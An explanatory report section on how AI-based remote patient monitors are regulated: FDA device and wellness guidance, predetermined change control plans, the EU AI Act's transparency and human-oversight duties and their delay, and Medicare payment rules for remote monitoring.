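Once a monitor counts as a medical device, the FDA's expectations for AI apply to its developer. The agency published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices from design to retirement. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA encourages developers to be open about how the model is built, validate it on representative groups of patients, address bias early and monitor the product after sale for problems such as drift.

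These are recommendations, and in April 2026 they were still a draft. MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, planned to issue a final version. The FDA had put the final version on the second of its two priority lists.

A manufacturer can send the FDA a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device's software and how the company will test them. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the company can make the covered changes without a new application for each one. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that a plan includes performance requirements for the changes, and that the device must remain safe and effective.

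Suppose a company expects to retrain its pause detector every year. In its plan, it could commit to testing each version on the same 5,000 expert-labelled recordings, and to releasing a version only if it finds at least 98% of the true pauses and raises no more false alerts than the previous version. A version that passes needs no new application. This could prevent disputes like the one over iRhythm's algorithm change.

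The plan depends on the quality of its test. If the 5,000 recordings come from an older patch, they can't show how the new version handles noise from the current patch. A plan also works best for changes the company can describe in advance. A company that builds on another firm's language model, as Sentinel's developers did, would find it hard to write a plan for a replacement model that doesn't exist yet.

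### Where the wellness rules leave watches

On 6 January 2026, the day it first issued the decision-support guidance, the FDA also revised *General Wellness* (2026), its policy on low-risk wellness products. Gonzalez and Newberger quote its conditions. A product that uses a non-invasive sensor, such as the light sensor in a watch, can estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, glucose or heart rate variability without being regulated as a device if the estimates are solely for wellness. The maker can't claim that the product diagnoses or treats disease, offer it as a substitute for an authorised device, or include outputs that guide medical care. Values that resemble clinical ones need validation, but the maker's own testing can be enough.

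This reverses the FDA's position in a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band that estimates blood pressure. The agency had argued that measuring blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Gonzalez and Newberger had thought that argument weak. They see the new policy as fairer to small companies, because the FDA used to tell them their products were devices while leaving similar functions on big companies' watches unregulated.

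Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the law itself exempts software intended only to encourage a healthy lifestyle, while wellness hardware is exempt only because the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules. The agency could therefore tighten its policy on hardware without a new law.

A watch's resting pulse display may be a wellness function, while software that detects atrial fibrillation from its ECG is a device function. Clinic software that predicts heart failure admissions from a watch's readings is a device, even if the watch is a wellness product. A monitoring programme could therefore run FDA-reviewed software on readings from a sensor that the agency has never reviewed. The FDA's draft pulse oximeter guidance wouldn't prevent this.

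The wellness policy also restricts the messages a watch can show its wearer. A message may state that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it may not call the reading abnormal or use a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people. Someone who gets such a message has to decide whether to phone a doctor without knowing what is wrong.

### Transparency and oversight under the EU's AI Act

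The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies transparency and oversight duties to many of the monitors that fall outside the FDA's review criterion. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent assessment before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices. Some of the lowest-risk devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, may not be classed as high-risk.

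The European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages give the official text of the duties that matter most for remote monitoring. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to make the system transparent enough for a hospital or clinic to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it, which for a watch-based monitor would surely include movement. "When appropriate", they must also report performance for particular groups of patients, which matters for blood oxygen readings on darker skin.

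Article 13 doesn't require an explanation with every alert. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the provider of an unexplained score could argue that it has nothing to describe. The provider would still have to show that a nurse can interpret the score, and could do so with validation results and guidance on what to check. This flexibility may be sensible, because there is little evidence that explanations improve decisions.

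Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely. The last two duties are difficult to apply to a filter that hides alerts. A nurse can't override a dismissal she never sees, and stopping the filter presumably means sending every alert to staff, who may be unable to cope with them. A provider could meet both duties by showing staff a sample of dismissed readings and specifying simpler alert limits to use when the AI is off.

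Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. It must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The FDA guidances described above are written for manufacturers, but Article 26 also makes the clinic responsible. A call centre whose nurses can see alerts but can't change treatment, as in BEAT-HF, might struggle to show that its overseers have enough authority.

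Patients get less from these articles. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, not medical devices in general. Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients, so it might cover a home system that sorts readings by urgency.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the Act's oversight duty will do much about automation bias. They argue that the Act focuses on AI providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect authorities to find it hard to enforce a duty to make people aware of it. In remote monitoring, context includes the number of alerts per nurse, which the AI provider doesn't control.

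*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover effective human oversight. An inspector can confirm that a screen has an override button and that staff attended a course. To learn whether staff would use the button, the inspector would have to mix known false alerts into their work and count how many they reject.

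### The delay, and the argument over double regulation

None of these three duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. In the meantime, AI monitors still have to meet the Medical Device Regulation, the EU's general law on devices.

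Many products will be exempt from the new duties even after that date. If a company puts a monitor model on the market before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design. This could discourage companies from improving older monitors. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, a deadline that may apply to systems in many public hospitals.

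The amendment weakened one duty that is already in force. Organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The legislators said the stricter duty was a burden, particularly on small companies.

The AI Act will apply on top of the Medical Device Regulation, and the device industry objects. MedTech Europe's *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argues for putting any AI requirements into device law to avoid overlapping duties. The European Parliament had proposed something similar, but the final text didn't include it, though machinery makers did get such an arrangement.

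The legislators argue that the AI Act covers risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, without duplicating product law. Companies can include the AI checks in their existing quality systems. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which AI duties can be limited because device law already gives equal protection. A separate European Commission (2025) proposal to revise device law would go further. Taylor Wessing says it would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

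The objection is somewhat persuasive for risk management and documentation, because two sets of similar paperwork would not make a monitor safer. It is less persuasive for Article 26, whose duties fall on hospitals and clinics, while device law mainly regulates manufacturers.

### What Medicare pays for

Device and AI laws control what companies can sell, and payment rules influence how clinics use those products. Medicare's ordinary payments for remote monitoring are based on data collection and staff time, not on whether patients' health improves.

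The 2026 physician fee schedule, which sets payments for remote monitoring, loosened the rules on billing for devices and staff time. A practice can now bill for supplying a device that records data on only 2 to 15 days out of 30, and gets the same amount as for 16 days or more. It can also bill for staff time after 10 minutes in a month, down from 20. Staff must still speak with the patient or a carer at least once that month.

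The shorter periods suit patients who need monitoring for only a week or two after leaving hospital. They may also make it easier to bill for devices that patients barely use. The health department's inspector general had already found that about 43% of patients who received remote monitoring in 2022 did not get all three parts of the service (setup, the device and treatment management).

Paying for staff time also weakens the financial case for good filtering, because only time that people spend counts. If software cuts the time a clinic needs for a patient from 20 minutes a month to 8, the clinic can still bill for the device but loses the payment for that patient's care. It gains financially only if it uses the saved time to look after more patients.

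Medicare also requires the device to meet the FDA's definition of a medical device. A watch sold only for wellness may not qualify, so a clinic that wants to use patients' own watches can't count on payment.

In December 2025, Medicare announced a ten-year test of a different approach, called ACCESS, planned to start in July 2026. It pays organisations that use technology to manage chronic conditions, and ties full payment to results such as lower blood pressure. These organisations have a reason to filter out useless alerts, because they earn nothing extra for the time spent reviewing them. But some patients who enrol when their blood pressure is unusually high will improve without any help, and a scheme that compares patients only with their own starting point would pay for that improvement.
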